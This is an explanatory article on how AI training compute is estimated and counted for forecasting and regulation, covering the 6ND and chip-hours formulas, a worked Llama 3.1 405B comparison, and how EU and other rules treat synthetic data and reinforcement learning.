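# Measuring and monitoring AI compute for forecasting and governance

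## What AI compute is and why two fields depend on measuring it

AI compute is the calculation used to train and run AI systems. The term also covers the hardware that does the calculating, which today means thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Forecasters use measurements of compute to project how capable AI systems will become, and when. Governments use them to decide which models and chips their rules cover. Both groups rely largely on estimates, because they do not do the calculating themselves and developers often keep the numbers private. Errors in those estimates lead to errors in forecast dates and legal decisions.

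### Operations, speed and hardware

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers. Floating point is the usual format in which computers hold numbers with a fractional part. Neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, do little besides add and multiply, so a count of these operations is a fair measure of the work a model took. But people count FLOPs differently. The numerical analyst Nicholas Higham (2023) writes that the original definition counted a multiplication followed by an addition as one flop, and that a 1989 textbook edition changed it to two. Some processors now do the pair in a single step. According to Lennart Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a four-part series on how compute affects AI progress, some people still count the pair once and others twice, so their counts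 of the same work can differ by a factor of two.

A FLOP is an amount of work, whereas FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. Heim compares the amount to the length of a route, which is fixed, while the travel time depends on the vehicle. Writers often mix the two up because "FLOPs" can be the plural of FLOP or an abbreviation of FLOP/s. *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, discusses a claim about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that involves the figure 10²³. A speed of 10²³ FLOP/s would be a hundred thousand times that of the fastest supercomputer of the time, which could do 10²³ FLOP in a little over a day at full speed.

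The speed on a chip's datasheet is a theoretical peak, and real workloads fall short of it. Heim explains why with a simple model of a computer in three parts: logic, which does the arithmetic; memory, which holds the numbers; and interconnect, which moves numbers between them. If the interconnect is too slow, the logic sits idle. The share of peak speed that a workload achieves is its utilisation. Utilisation tends to fall when many chips work together, so ten chips of equal speed deliver less than ten times the speed of one. The peak itself depends on the number format. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 that has become the usual yardstick, has a peak of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about double that with 8-bit numbers, which are shorter and less precise.

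Even an accurate peak speed can be a poor measure of how much work chips can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared all the AI chips sold by mid-2025 with all those sold by mid-2026. Their combined peak speed in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6 times, but their capacity to serve AI agents, programs that work through long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6 times, because that work depends heavily on memory and on traffic between chips. The Russian technology site iXBT, which reported the comparison in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that the 4.6 figure is a modelled potential and that, in a check with one real model, Nvidia's GB300 chip reached about half the throughput Epoch AI had calculated.

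Large models need many chips at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system. One of its examples is an Amazon cluster with 20,000 H100s, which by the paper's calculation draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

Developers use this hardware for training and inference. In training, the computer runs a very large amount of data through the model and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its output improves. In inference, the finished model produces output for a user. Training takes vastly more operations than producing a single answer, but a popular service produces answers continuously. Sastry and colleagues cite company figures from around 2021 that put inference at 60 per cent of the energy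 Google used for machine learning and at 90 per cent of Amazon's workload. Those shares are for whole cloud and internet businesses and do not apply to a company that builds frontier models, the most capable of their time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training.

Forecasters and governments care about these quantities because of scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its "loss" is a score that falls as the predictions get better. Sastry and colleagues reproduce a 2020 result from Kaplan and colleagues, who found that loss follows a power law in compute. In its simplest form this is L = aC⁻ᵇ, where L is loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants fitted to experiments, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts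 the loss by the same percentage. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the curves have a different shape, though the returns to scale remained strong. The law predicts loss, but success at a particular task, such as a type of mathematics problem, can appear suddenly. Researchers dispute how much of this suddenness comes from scoring answers as simply right or wrong.

### A training run, a company's capacity, the world's stock

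"How much compute?" can be a question about three different objects, and figures for one of them regularly turn up in arguments about another.

The smallest thing to measure is the compute used in one training run, counted in FLOP. By convention, the figure covers only the final run that produced the model. Developers also make many trial runs, and Heim warns that a project's total compute can differ considerably from that of its final run. Sevilla and colleagues (2023), in *Please Report Your Compute*, give estimates ranging from 7 × 10⁵ FLOP for the Perceptron, a 1958 neural network, to as much as 3 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The largest run on public record in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

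| Amount of calculation | FLOP | The same in H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 for one hour | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| A speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for one day (a "petaFLOP/s-day") | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 24 |
| One H100 for one year | 3.2 × 10²² | 8,760 |
| Training GPT-3 (2020) | about 3 × 10²³ | about 83,000 |
| Training GPT-4 (2023) | up to 3 × 10²⁵ | up to 8.3 million |
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 140 million |

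The H100-hours in the table assume the 16-bit peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and full utilisation, which no real run achieves. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would complete a run the size of Grok 4's in 58 days at peak, but would need nearly five months at 40 per cent utilisation.

An organisation's capacity is a speed, and analysts usually state it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the use of 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is 1.58 million, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it is uncertain which of the two had more. The totals also depend on which compute is counted as an organisation's. OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, so counting only those it owns would give a total close to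 zero. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including this work might raise OpenAI's total by around a quarter.

The third object is the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 amounted to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Chips have to be installed before they can run anything, so only about 16 million were in use by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Estimating how much AI the world could run at that date requires the number installed, while checking sales against factory output requires the number sold.

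Estimating a model's training compute from a count of chips requires knowing how long the chips ran, at what utilisation, and what share of them worked on that model. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete more than twenty runs the size of GPT-4's in a month. This figure is an upper limit on what the owner can do in that time. It does not show whether the owner trained one large model, trained twenty smaller ones, or only answered users' questions.

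### The claim that accurate measurement comes first

Several of the works already named argue that forecasting and governance both need good compute figures, but they come from a small circle of researchers. Heim is a lead author of the 2024 paper with Sastry, he built his 2021 dataset with Sevilla, and Sevilla and colleagues thank him for comments in their article. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent works would be, and the argument has to be judged on its reasoning.

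Progress in AI depends on compute, data, algorithms and skilled people, and Heim calls compute "probably the easiest input" to estimate quantitatively. Compute can be measured as an amount, whereas data and algorithms vary in quality in many ways. Sastry and colleagues add that the available measures of skilled people, such as citation counts, are poor. In practice, though, Heim found that most publications gave no compute figure, and most entries in his dataset of 57 systems were best guesses. Sevilla and colleagues found that none of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three leading AI conferences in 2021 stated their compute unambiguously. Part of the problem was that profilers, programs that count a computer's operations as it works, sometimes counted too many and sometimes too few.

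Sevilla and colleagues argue that if developers reported compute and performance together, researchers could estimate how performance depends on compute. They could then extend the trend in compute to forecast which capabilities might come next, early enough to prepare for the risks. The same records would help separate progress due to scale from progress due to better algorithms. Wrong compute figures would distort both the estimated relationship and the compute trend used in the forecast.

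Sastry and colleagues base the case for governance on four properties that compute has and the other inputs to AI mostly lack. It is detectable, because training a frontier model takes a large building full of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it and a chip busy with one job cannot do another, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is also quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of data-centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip, when the paper came out. Ownership of the chips has since become more concentrated too. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from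 63 per cent in early 2024. Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could allow governments to see who is building what, steer compute towards useful projects and enforce rules.

The argument is weakest on quantifiability. The paper's summary states that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". This is reasonable for hardware, since an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. The compute behind a particular model is harder to measure, and a footnote in the same paper concedes that the measures for it are "not yet fully standardized". The other properties do not solve this problem. Imagery may show a data centre, but a government needs the operator's records to learn which models it trains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) applies this criticism to existing law. The EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order both set thresholds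 in FLOP, on the assumption that someone can reliably measure or report training compute, but neither came with an independent technical way to verify the reported figures.

The claim that accurate measurement is a prerequisite for forecasting and governance is too vague to test, but it can be split into two claims that evidence can support or undermine. First, a forecast needs the right level of compute at some date and the right growth rate from there. If every estimate in a dataset is twice the true value, the level is wrong but the growth rate is still right. If the estimates get worse as developers disclose less, the growth rate will be wrong too. Second, rules need a figure that a lawmaker can define, a developer can report and a regulator can check. A figure may meet only some of these requirements. For example, a company's internal log may be precise to three digits but impossible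 for an outsider to confirm.

A FLOP count is not enough to judge a model, but it still needs to be measured carefully, since nobody can say how much more a developer gets from each operation without knowing the number of operations. Sastry and colleagues themselves call training compute only a high-level proxy for capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure closely tied to the loss in the scaling laws. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers this to compute alone because much recent progress has come from getting more out of each operation. However, perplexity scores shift with the test data and with how a model splits text into pieces, and they reflect only pre-training,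 the first and broadest stage of training.

The early literature barely addresses how accurate compute figures have to be. After listing ways people miscount operations, Heim remarks in passing that he does not think these errors matter much for the trend, because training compute was doubling every six months. At that rate, a factor-of-two error equals six months of growth, which many forecasters would accept. He adds that the same confusions mattered a great deal in his earlier work on small devices.

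When a model is close to a fixed threshold, a factor-of-two error in its compute estimate can put it on the wrong side. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would train a model with at least 10²⁷ operations before June 2027. The largest estimate at the time was for Grok 4, at exactly half that amount, and according to the question's background text, developers often don't disclose the true figures. A regulator has the same problem when a model is close to a legal threshold and, unlike a forecaster, may have to defend the answer in court.

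## Two ways to calculate the compute of a training run

People calculate the compute of a training run because they cannot measure it directly. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* reports that none of the profilers tested could handle a whole training run. The calculation is usually done in one of two ways, both of which OpenAI used in a 2018 article, *AI and Compute*. An architecture-based estimate uses the number of operations the model requires for each piece of data and the amount of data. A hardware-based estimate uses the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast.

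### Counting operations: C = 6ND

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Nearly all the arithmetic in a layer is matrix multiplication. To make each outgoing number, the layer multiplies each incoming number by a parameter and adds up the products. A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six of these parameters. Each output needs three multiplications, two additions and usually one more addition for a constant. That makes twelve operations for six parameters, or two per parameter, and the ratio is the same for a layer with thousands of inputs. Sending one token through a model with N parameters, called a forward pass, therefore takes about 2N operations.

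Training adds a backward pass. The training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, then works back through the layers to find out how to change each parameter. It does two calculations at every layer:

- It works out how the error depends on each parameter. This means multiplying the error at each output by each input and adding the result to a running total for the current batch of tokens, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter.
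- It works out how the error depends on the layer's inputs, because the layer before needs that information for its own calculation. This is another matrix multiplication with the same parameters, so it also takes two operations per parameter.

The backward pass therefore costs 4N operations per token and the two passes together cost 6N. If D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, then

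C ≈ 6ND.

The formula leaves out some small items. Updating the parameters adds little computation per token, because the program does it only once per batch and a batch can contain millions of tokens. The first layer can skip the second backward calculation because no layer comes before it. Developers sometimes freeze part of a model while training the rest, and a frozen parameter takes four operations per token because the program skips the first backward calculation. The figure of four comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC).

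D counts every token processed, including repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, which makes D about 10 trillion and the training compute about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one if it is trained on enough data. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses 6ND to compare models and puts Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, at 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama-3.2-3B is nearly twice the size but was trained on 9 trillion tokens, and comes to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

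A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and selects a few of them for each token. The other experts aren't used for that token, so N in the formula must be the number of active parameters. For a model that has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, entering the total would overstate training compute tenfold. *UberWeb*, Erben and colleagues, and *Estimation*, Epoch AI's documentation for its database of models, all use active parameters. An outsider who knows only the advertised size of such a model has to guess the active share to use the formula.

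### Where 6ND goes wrong

The formula assumes that each parameter does one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and that everything else takes little compute. The second assumption fails for long inputs. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each token with the others in the text to determine which are relevant to it. These comparisons take operations but involve no parameters, so the formula leaves them out. *LIMINAL* (2025), a paper on how fast chips can run language models, writes out the forward pass of Meta's Llama 3 models term by term. Two of the terms, one for comparing tokens and one for combining the results, grow with the length of the text.

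How much they add is easy to work out. Call the length of the text S and the model's width d, the width being how many numbers represent each token. The two terms together cost 4Sd operations per token in each layer. A model that predicts the next token only looks backwards, so on average it needs half of the comparisons, which leaves 2Sd. A layer of typical proportions has about 12d² parameters and so costs 24d² operations per token without the comparisons. Attention therefore adds a fraction

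2Sd / 24d² = S / 12d

to the forward pass, and the same fraction to the backward pass. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has a width of 16,384. With texts of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 4 per cent to its compute. With texts of 131,072 tokens it adds 67 per cent, and a developer who trained mainly on texts of that length would get a seriously low answer from 6ND.

The European Commission tries to turn this into a rule in a footnote, which permits 6ND when the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of input tokens. This looks like a mistake, because by the calculation above the width should be much larger than a twelfth of the number of input tokens. As printed, the condition rules out almost nothing. A model with a million parameters would meet it with an input of a million tokens.

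The formula 6ND overcounts the compute for some parameters. A language model stores a table with a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and looking up a list takes no arithmetic. This makes little difference in a large model, but in the original transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models build, about 62 million of the 213 million parameters are in such tables. Epoch AI counts 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for its training by going through the model layer by layer. Using the full parameter count in 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly 40 per cent more.

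Other parameters are used in far more operations. Convolutional networks, which process images, apply the same small filter at many positions in an image. A worked example in Epoch AI's guide has a layer of 16 filters with 2,000 parameters in all, applied to an image of 400 by 400 points. Each filter produces 40,000 outputs and each output takes about 250 operations, so a forward pass through the layer takes 160 million operations, or 80,000 per parameter. The guide gives 10¹² for this layer, which is 6,400 times too high, because the example squares the height and width of the image where it should square the width of the filter. The guide's table of layers has the right formula, but the table in Epoch AI's newer documentation repeats the wrong one. Language models don't use this type of layer, so the error doesn't affect estimates for them.

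### Counting chips and hours: C = N × L × H × U

The hardware-based formula multiplies the number of chips (N, which here does not mean parameters), the time they ran in seconds (L), the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s (H), and utilisation (U). If the number of chips changed during the run, the total is the sum of the separate results for each period.

Epoch AI illustrates the method with Image GPT, an OpenAI model from 2020 that generates pictures. OpenAI reported that it took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 V100 chips for one day or any equivalent combination. The V100's peak with 16-bit numbers is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a day has 86,400 seconds, so at 30 per cent utilisation

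C = 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

OpenAI had published neither the number format nor the utilisation, so two of the inputs are guesses.

Utilisation is usually the hardest of the four to find out. The published values that Epoch AI collected run from 25 per cent for GPT-3 to 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA, with one report of 62 per cent for a Google system. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models, and Epoch AI considers 30 to 50 per cent typical of large runs. Even if everything else about a run is known, a compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.7 if utilisation is chosen from the narrower range, or by a factor of three if it is chosen from the wider one.

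Even a published utilisation can mislead, because there are two ways to define it. Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, counts only the operations that the training method requires, while hardware FLOP utilisation counts all the operations the chips perform. The second figure is higher when developers recalculate some intermediate results from the forward pass for use in the backward pass, which they often do because storing them all takes a lot of memory. Recalculating everything adds a second forward pass, so the chips perform 8N operations per token instead of the required 6N. The same run could then have an MFU of 39 per cent and a hardware utilisation of 52 per cent, and using the second number would raise the compute estimate by a third.

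Whether to count recalculation depends on what the estimate is for. Recalculation uses electricity but doesn't improve the model, and if it is counted, two developers who trained identical models could report different totals only because one had less memory. The European Commission tells developers that they may leave recalculation out. However, its hardware formula uses the average percentage of GPU utilisation without specifying which kind, so a developer who used the hardware figure would include the recalculation that the same document allows it to omit.

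Idle time causes a similar problem. Developers normally measure MFU while training is running smoothly, but large runs stop often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the Llama 3 family, reports 466 interruptions during a 54-day period of training the largest model, most of them unexpected and mainly due to faulty hardware. Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time on useful training. If L includes the stoppages, U must be an average over them too, and an MFU measured between stoppages will be too high.

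### Number formats and sparse peaks

Nvidia gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format, so assuming the wrong one doubles or halves the compute estimate. Erben and colleagues describe 16-bit training as the industry standard, at least among developers who publish their methods. They say 8-bit training is beginning to spread and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. For older models, the usual guess is 32-bit, and the uncertainty can be larger. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100. Its developers did not report the format or whether they used the chip's special matrix circuits, so the compute could differ by a factor of four.

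Utilisation is a percentage of a particular peak speed, so the calculation has to use that same peak. An H100 doing 400 trillion useful operations a second is at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak and 20 per cent of its 8-bit peak. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by 40 per cent would double the result. Developers could prevent this error by publishing the speed achieved per chip, as Meta did for Llama 3.

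The second mistake is to use a datasheet's peak speed for sparse models. Some Nvidia chips have a mode for models in which two out of every four parameters are zero. The chip skips the zeros and processes a matrix twice as fast, so the manufacturer can advertise double the peak speed. Epoch AI points out that the datasheet of the A100, the H100's predecessor, marks these figures with an asterisk, and that they are relevant only to inference. An ordinary training run never reaches them. For the H100, the doubling raises the peak from 989 to about 1,979, which is also its 8-bit peak without sparsity, so a reader who finds 1,979 in a table can't tell from the number alone which peak it is. Making both mistakes would make the answer wrong by a factor of four.

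The architecture-based method avoids all of this because it counts a multiplication as one operation, however many bits the numbers have. An 8-bit multiplication is arguably less work than a 32-bit one, but Erben and colleagues argue that it makes sense to count them alike when judging capability, because a model trained in 32-bit is only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit with the same number of operations. The European Commission requires operations to be counted this way.

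Erben and colleagues are less consistent about more extreme formats. BitNet is an experimental design that uses one-bit parameters and replaces most multiplications with additions. They suggest that for such models the 6 in the formula might fall to 0.16, which they get by dividing 6 by the energy saving, a factor of about 38. The result is therefore a measure of energy, even though it is expressed in FLOP. In the next sentence, they recommend counting the operations the chips actually perform, which would give a much higher number because it would include every addition, however little electricity it uses.

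### Llama 3.1 405B, calculated both ways

Few developers publish enough for both calculations. Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters that it released in July 2024. The number of training tokens was 15.6 trillion, according to aniketmi, in *the llama 3 herd of models*, a blogger's notes on Meta's paper. So

6ND = 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is also the training budget that Meta gives in the paper. Meta's model card, the summary sheet that accompanies a release, rounds the tokens to about 15 trillion, and with that number the answer would be 4 per cent lower.

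Erben and colleagues also report a detailed count that includes attention, which comes to 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations. They assume that about 5 per cent of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens and the rest used texts of about 8,000. The fraction S/12d gives the same result, because it adds 4 per cent for most of the tokens and 67 per cent for the remaining twentieth, an average of 7 per cent. The true figure is probably slightly lower. Meta lengthened the texts in six stages, so much of that twentieth was shorter than 131,000 tokens, and it also stopped the model from comparing tokens from different documents. Nvidia's own count for the same model is too high. It gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for a text of 8,192 tokens, which is 9 per cent above 6ND and about what one gets by including comparisons with later tokens, which the model never uses.

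For the hardware-based estimate, the model card gives 30.84 million H100-hours for this model, in the copy that accompanies Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*. (The same table has a more prominent total of 39.3 million, but that covers two smaller models as well.) The paper puts the number of chips at up to 16,384, so the hours correspond to about 78 days on the full cluster. Meta trained in BF16 and measured an MFU of 43 per cent on 8,192 chips, 41 per cent on 16,384, and 38 per cent in the stage with the longest texts. Taking the middle value:

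C = 30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

With 38 or 43 per cent the result would be 4.2 or 4.7 × 10²⁵.

| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | FLOP | Compared with 6ND |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | |
| Detailed count by Erben and colleagues | 4.06 × 10²⁵ | +7% |
| Hardware, 41% utilisation | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | +19% |
| Hardware, 41% utilisation, a tenth of the time lost | 4.05 × 10²⁵ | +7% |

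Attention accounts for 7 points of the 19 per cent gap, and lost time could account for the rest. Meta's MFU figures cover only the time when the chips were training. If the chips spent a tenth of the 30.84 million hours restarting or waiting, the hardware estimate falls to 4.05 × 10²⁵, almost exactly the detailed count. The evidence isn't precise enough to confirm the match, because "above 90 per cent" of time spent training could mean 91 or 98, and it isn't clear from the model card whether the hours include interruptions or the fine-tuning that followed the main run. But each of these uncertainties amounts to a few per cent, and all the estimates in the table are within 20 per cent of one another. By comparison, using the H100's 8-bit or sparse peak by mistake would have given 9 × 10²⁵.

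### How far the two methods agree

Llama is a favourable case because Meta disclosed so much. Epoch AI made both estimates for a few models where that was possible, and the two never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues, in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of two even when some inputs were guesses. Sevilla is one of Erben's co-authors and the director of Epoch AI, so the two results are not independent. The comparisons also cover only models with relatively open developers, so they are weak evidence about how closely the estimates would agree for a model for which nearly every input is a guess.

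One example in the European Commission's guidelines looks much worse. An unnamed language model with a billion parameters took 370,000 H100-hours, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 50 per cent utilisation. Under 6ND, a model of that size would have had to process about 110 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model in the same annex. Either the chips ran at far below 50 per cent utilisation, or the hours include work other than training this model. A second estimate from the architecture would have exposed the problem.

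Agreement between the methods can also be weak evidence that the estimate is right. Nvidia's instructions for measuring MFU are to multiply the number of texts in a batch by the operations each text requires, which are calculated from the architecture, then divide by the time the batch took, the number of chips and their peak speed. If a developer puts the resulting percentage into the hardware formula, the chips, the time and the peak speed cancel out, leaving the developer's own operation count multiplied by the number of texts. The two methods then have to agree, apart from lost time, and any mistake in the operation count will appear in both results. Meta's MFU for Llama likewise already contains Meta's count of the operations, so the comparison mainly tests the hours. The methods are independent only if utilisation comes from another source, such as similar models, which brings back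 the uncertainty of 1.7 or more.

### Choosing between them

Epoch AI recommends counting operations wherever possible, because utilisation is hard to estimate. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as the main one for regulation. The two recommendations are for people with access to different information. Epoch AI is usually estimating from outside, so it has to guess utilisation, but an open model's parameter count and number of training tokens may be public. A regulator can demand records from the developer, who has to track chips and hours anyway because they cost so much.

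Erben and colleagues give three reasons for choosing the hardware method. It is simple to apply, and it works for any training technique, including ones that don't fit 6ND. For example, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, ran its network many times to search for each move during training, and a count of chips and hours includes the compute used for this search without anyone having to model it. The hardware method also protects developers' secrets. The architecture-based method requires the number of active parameters and the size of the training data, which developers guard closely, while the number of chips and their utilisation are usually less sensitive. A cloud company that rents out the chips could confirm a rough figure without seeing the model.

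The argument about secrets holds only partly, because calculating MFU requires knowing the architecture. A developer can disclose the percentage without the architecture, but the regulator then has no way to check it. Without relying on the developer's figure, the regulator can still estimate a range. For Llama 3.1 405B, the number of chips, the hours they ran and their peak speed set a ceiling of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the usual utilisations of 20 to 60 per cent narrow this to between 2.2 and 6.6 × 10²⁵. That would be enough to place the model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but the range for a training run a third as large would include values on both sides of the threshold.

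Before training begins, the architecture-based method has the advantage, since the developer chooses the parameters and the tokens. Meta worked in this order. It fixed a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, used small experiments to find the best model for that amount, and got an answer of 402 billion parameters, close to what it then built. A developer can project chips and hours too, but has to predict utilisation, and hardware faults or even hot afternoons can change it. (Meta saw its speed vary by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.)

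The architecture-based method is also the only one that can separate techniques. It builds the total from the operations of each training phase, so a developer can state how much compute each technique used and leave out any that a rule exempts. Developers can't do this with chip logs if several jobs share the same chips, because current tools can't measure the utilisation of each job. They would have to run exempt and non-exempt work on separate machines, which could slow down the training. A developer's chip logs also omit computation on other companies' hardware, such as the generation of training data that it bought from another company's model over the internet. Erben and colleagues therefore qualify their recommendation. They say the hardware method works well if the law counts whole phases of training, but that lawmakers who want to exclude particular techniques will need the architecture-based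 method and the confidential details it requires.

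## Which computation counts towards a model's total

The formulas in the previous section give the number of operations in a piece of work, but even a developer with perfect logs has to decide which work counts towards a model's total. Before a company releases a language model, it runs experiments, abandons some versions, and often has older models write part of the training text. After the main training run, it trains the model further. Including or excluding this work can change the total by far more than the factor of 1.7 that separated the two methods of calculation.

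Most of the difficulty in deciding what to count comes from techniques that developers have added to pre-training. Synthetic data is training material that a model generated. In distillation, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model, usually a larger one, gives to each possible next token. Distillation can also mean training the student on the teacher's finished text. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers to a problem, something scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The scorer can be a simple program that checks a mathematical result, or another neural network, called a reward model, that somebody had to train first.

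### One model, two totals

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 10¹¹ active parameters on 10¹³ tokens, including 1.5 × 10¹² synthetic tokens generated by the developer's private teacher model, which has 10¹² active parameters. The model then generates 3 × 10¹² tokens in reinforcement learning and trains on all of them. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or two operations per active parameter, while training on it takes six.

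| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the synthetic data | 2 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹² | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating answers in reinforcement learning | 2 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹² | 6 × 10²³ |
| Training on those answers | 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 1.14 × 10²⁵ |
| Total without the synthetic data | | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP. This model exceeds the threshold only if the compute used to generate its synthetic data is counted.

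We count eight operations per parameter for each token in reinforcement learning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the same factor, 8N, in its formula for total compute. This factor applies when the model trains exactly once on every token it generates. A developer who discards half the answers before training still uses compute to generate them.

The example assumes a large amount of synthetic data. Generating it takes half as much compute as pre-training, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the proportion was about a quarter for phi-4, a model known for its heavy use of synthetic data. With phi-4's proportion, the example's total would be 9.9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold.

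### Four sets of rules

The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* is a short brief from an association of large AI developers. The European Commission published its rules in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines, which don't bind developers but are the basis for its enforcement. Erben and colleagues proposed a different boundary in a study for the Joint Research Centre; the study does not represent the Commission's position. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) wrote *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* for lawmakers in general, and mainly wanted to stop developers from gaming the count. None of the four sources is as neutral as a standards body might be. The Forum represents companies that the rules would cover, and Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group focused on AI risks that also funds his two co-authors.

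| | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | No rule | Count, unless public | Leave out if reusable | Count, unless already openly available |
| Discarded samples | No rule | Count, unless public | Leave out if reusable | Count |
| Discarded branches and failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
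| Distillation teachers | No rule | Leave out their training | Leave out their training, count running them | Count both |
| Reward models | No rule | Leave out their training | Leave out their training, count running them if the output is specific to the model | Count both |
| Recomputation | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out, in effect | Count |
| Merged models | Count all parts if the developer trains them further together | Count all parts | Count a shared base once, then add each part's own training | Count, unless already openly available |

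Casper and colleagues' broad principle is to count all computation the developer uses upstream of the finished system. Some of their entries, such as the one for reward models, follow from this principle rather than a specific rule. They even count multiplications by zero if the hardware performs them. Erben and colleagues have no separate rule for recomputation (repeating calculations to save memory), but the utilisation measure they use excludes it.

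The Commission has two definitions of training compute. Its guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose, and for this test developers count only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. For the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold they count cumulative compute, which is broader. If generating answers doesn't count as a direct contribution, the invented model's training compute is 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the narrower definition and 1.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the broader one.

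### Synthetic data and the test of reusability

Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the law's explanatory introduction, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards cumulative compute. The Commission therefore tells developers to include the forward passes that produced the data, even for samples they discarded. In its example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100. If the developer of the invented model had also kept only one sample in ten, generating the synthetic data alone would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the threshold.

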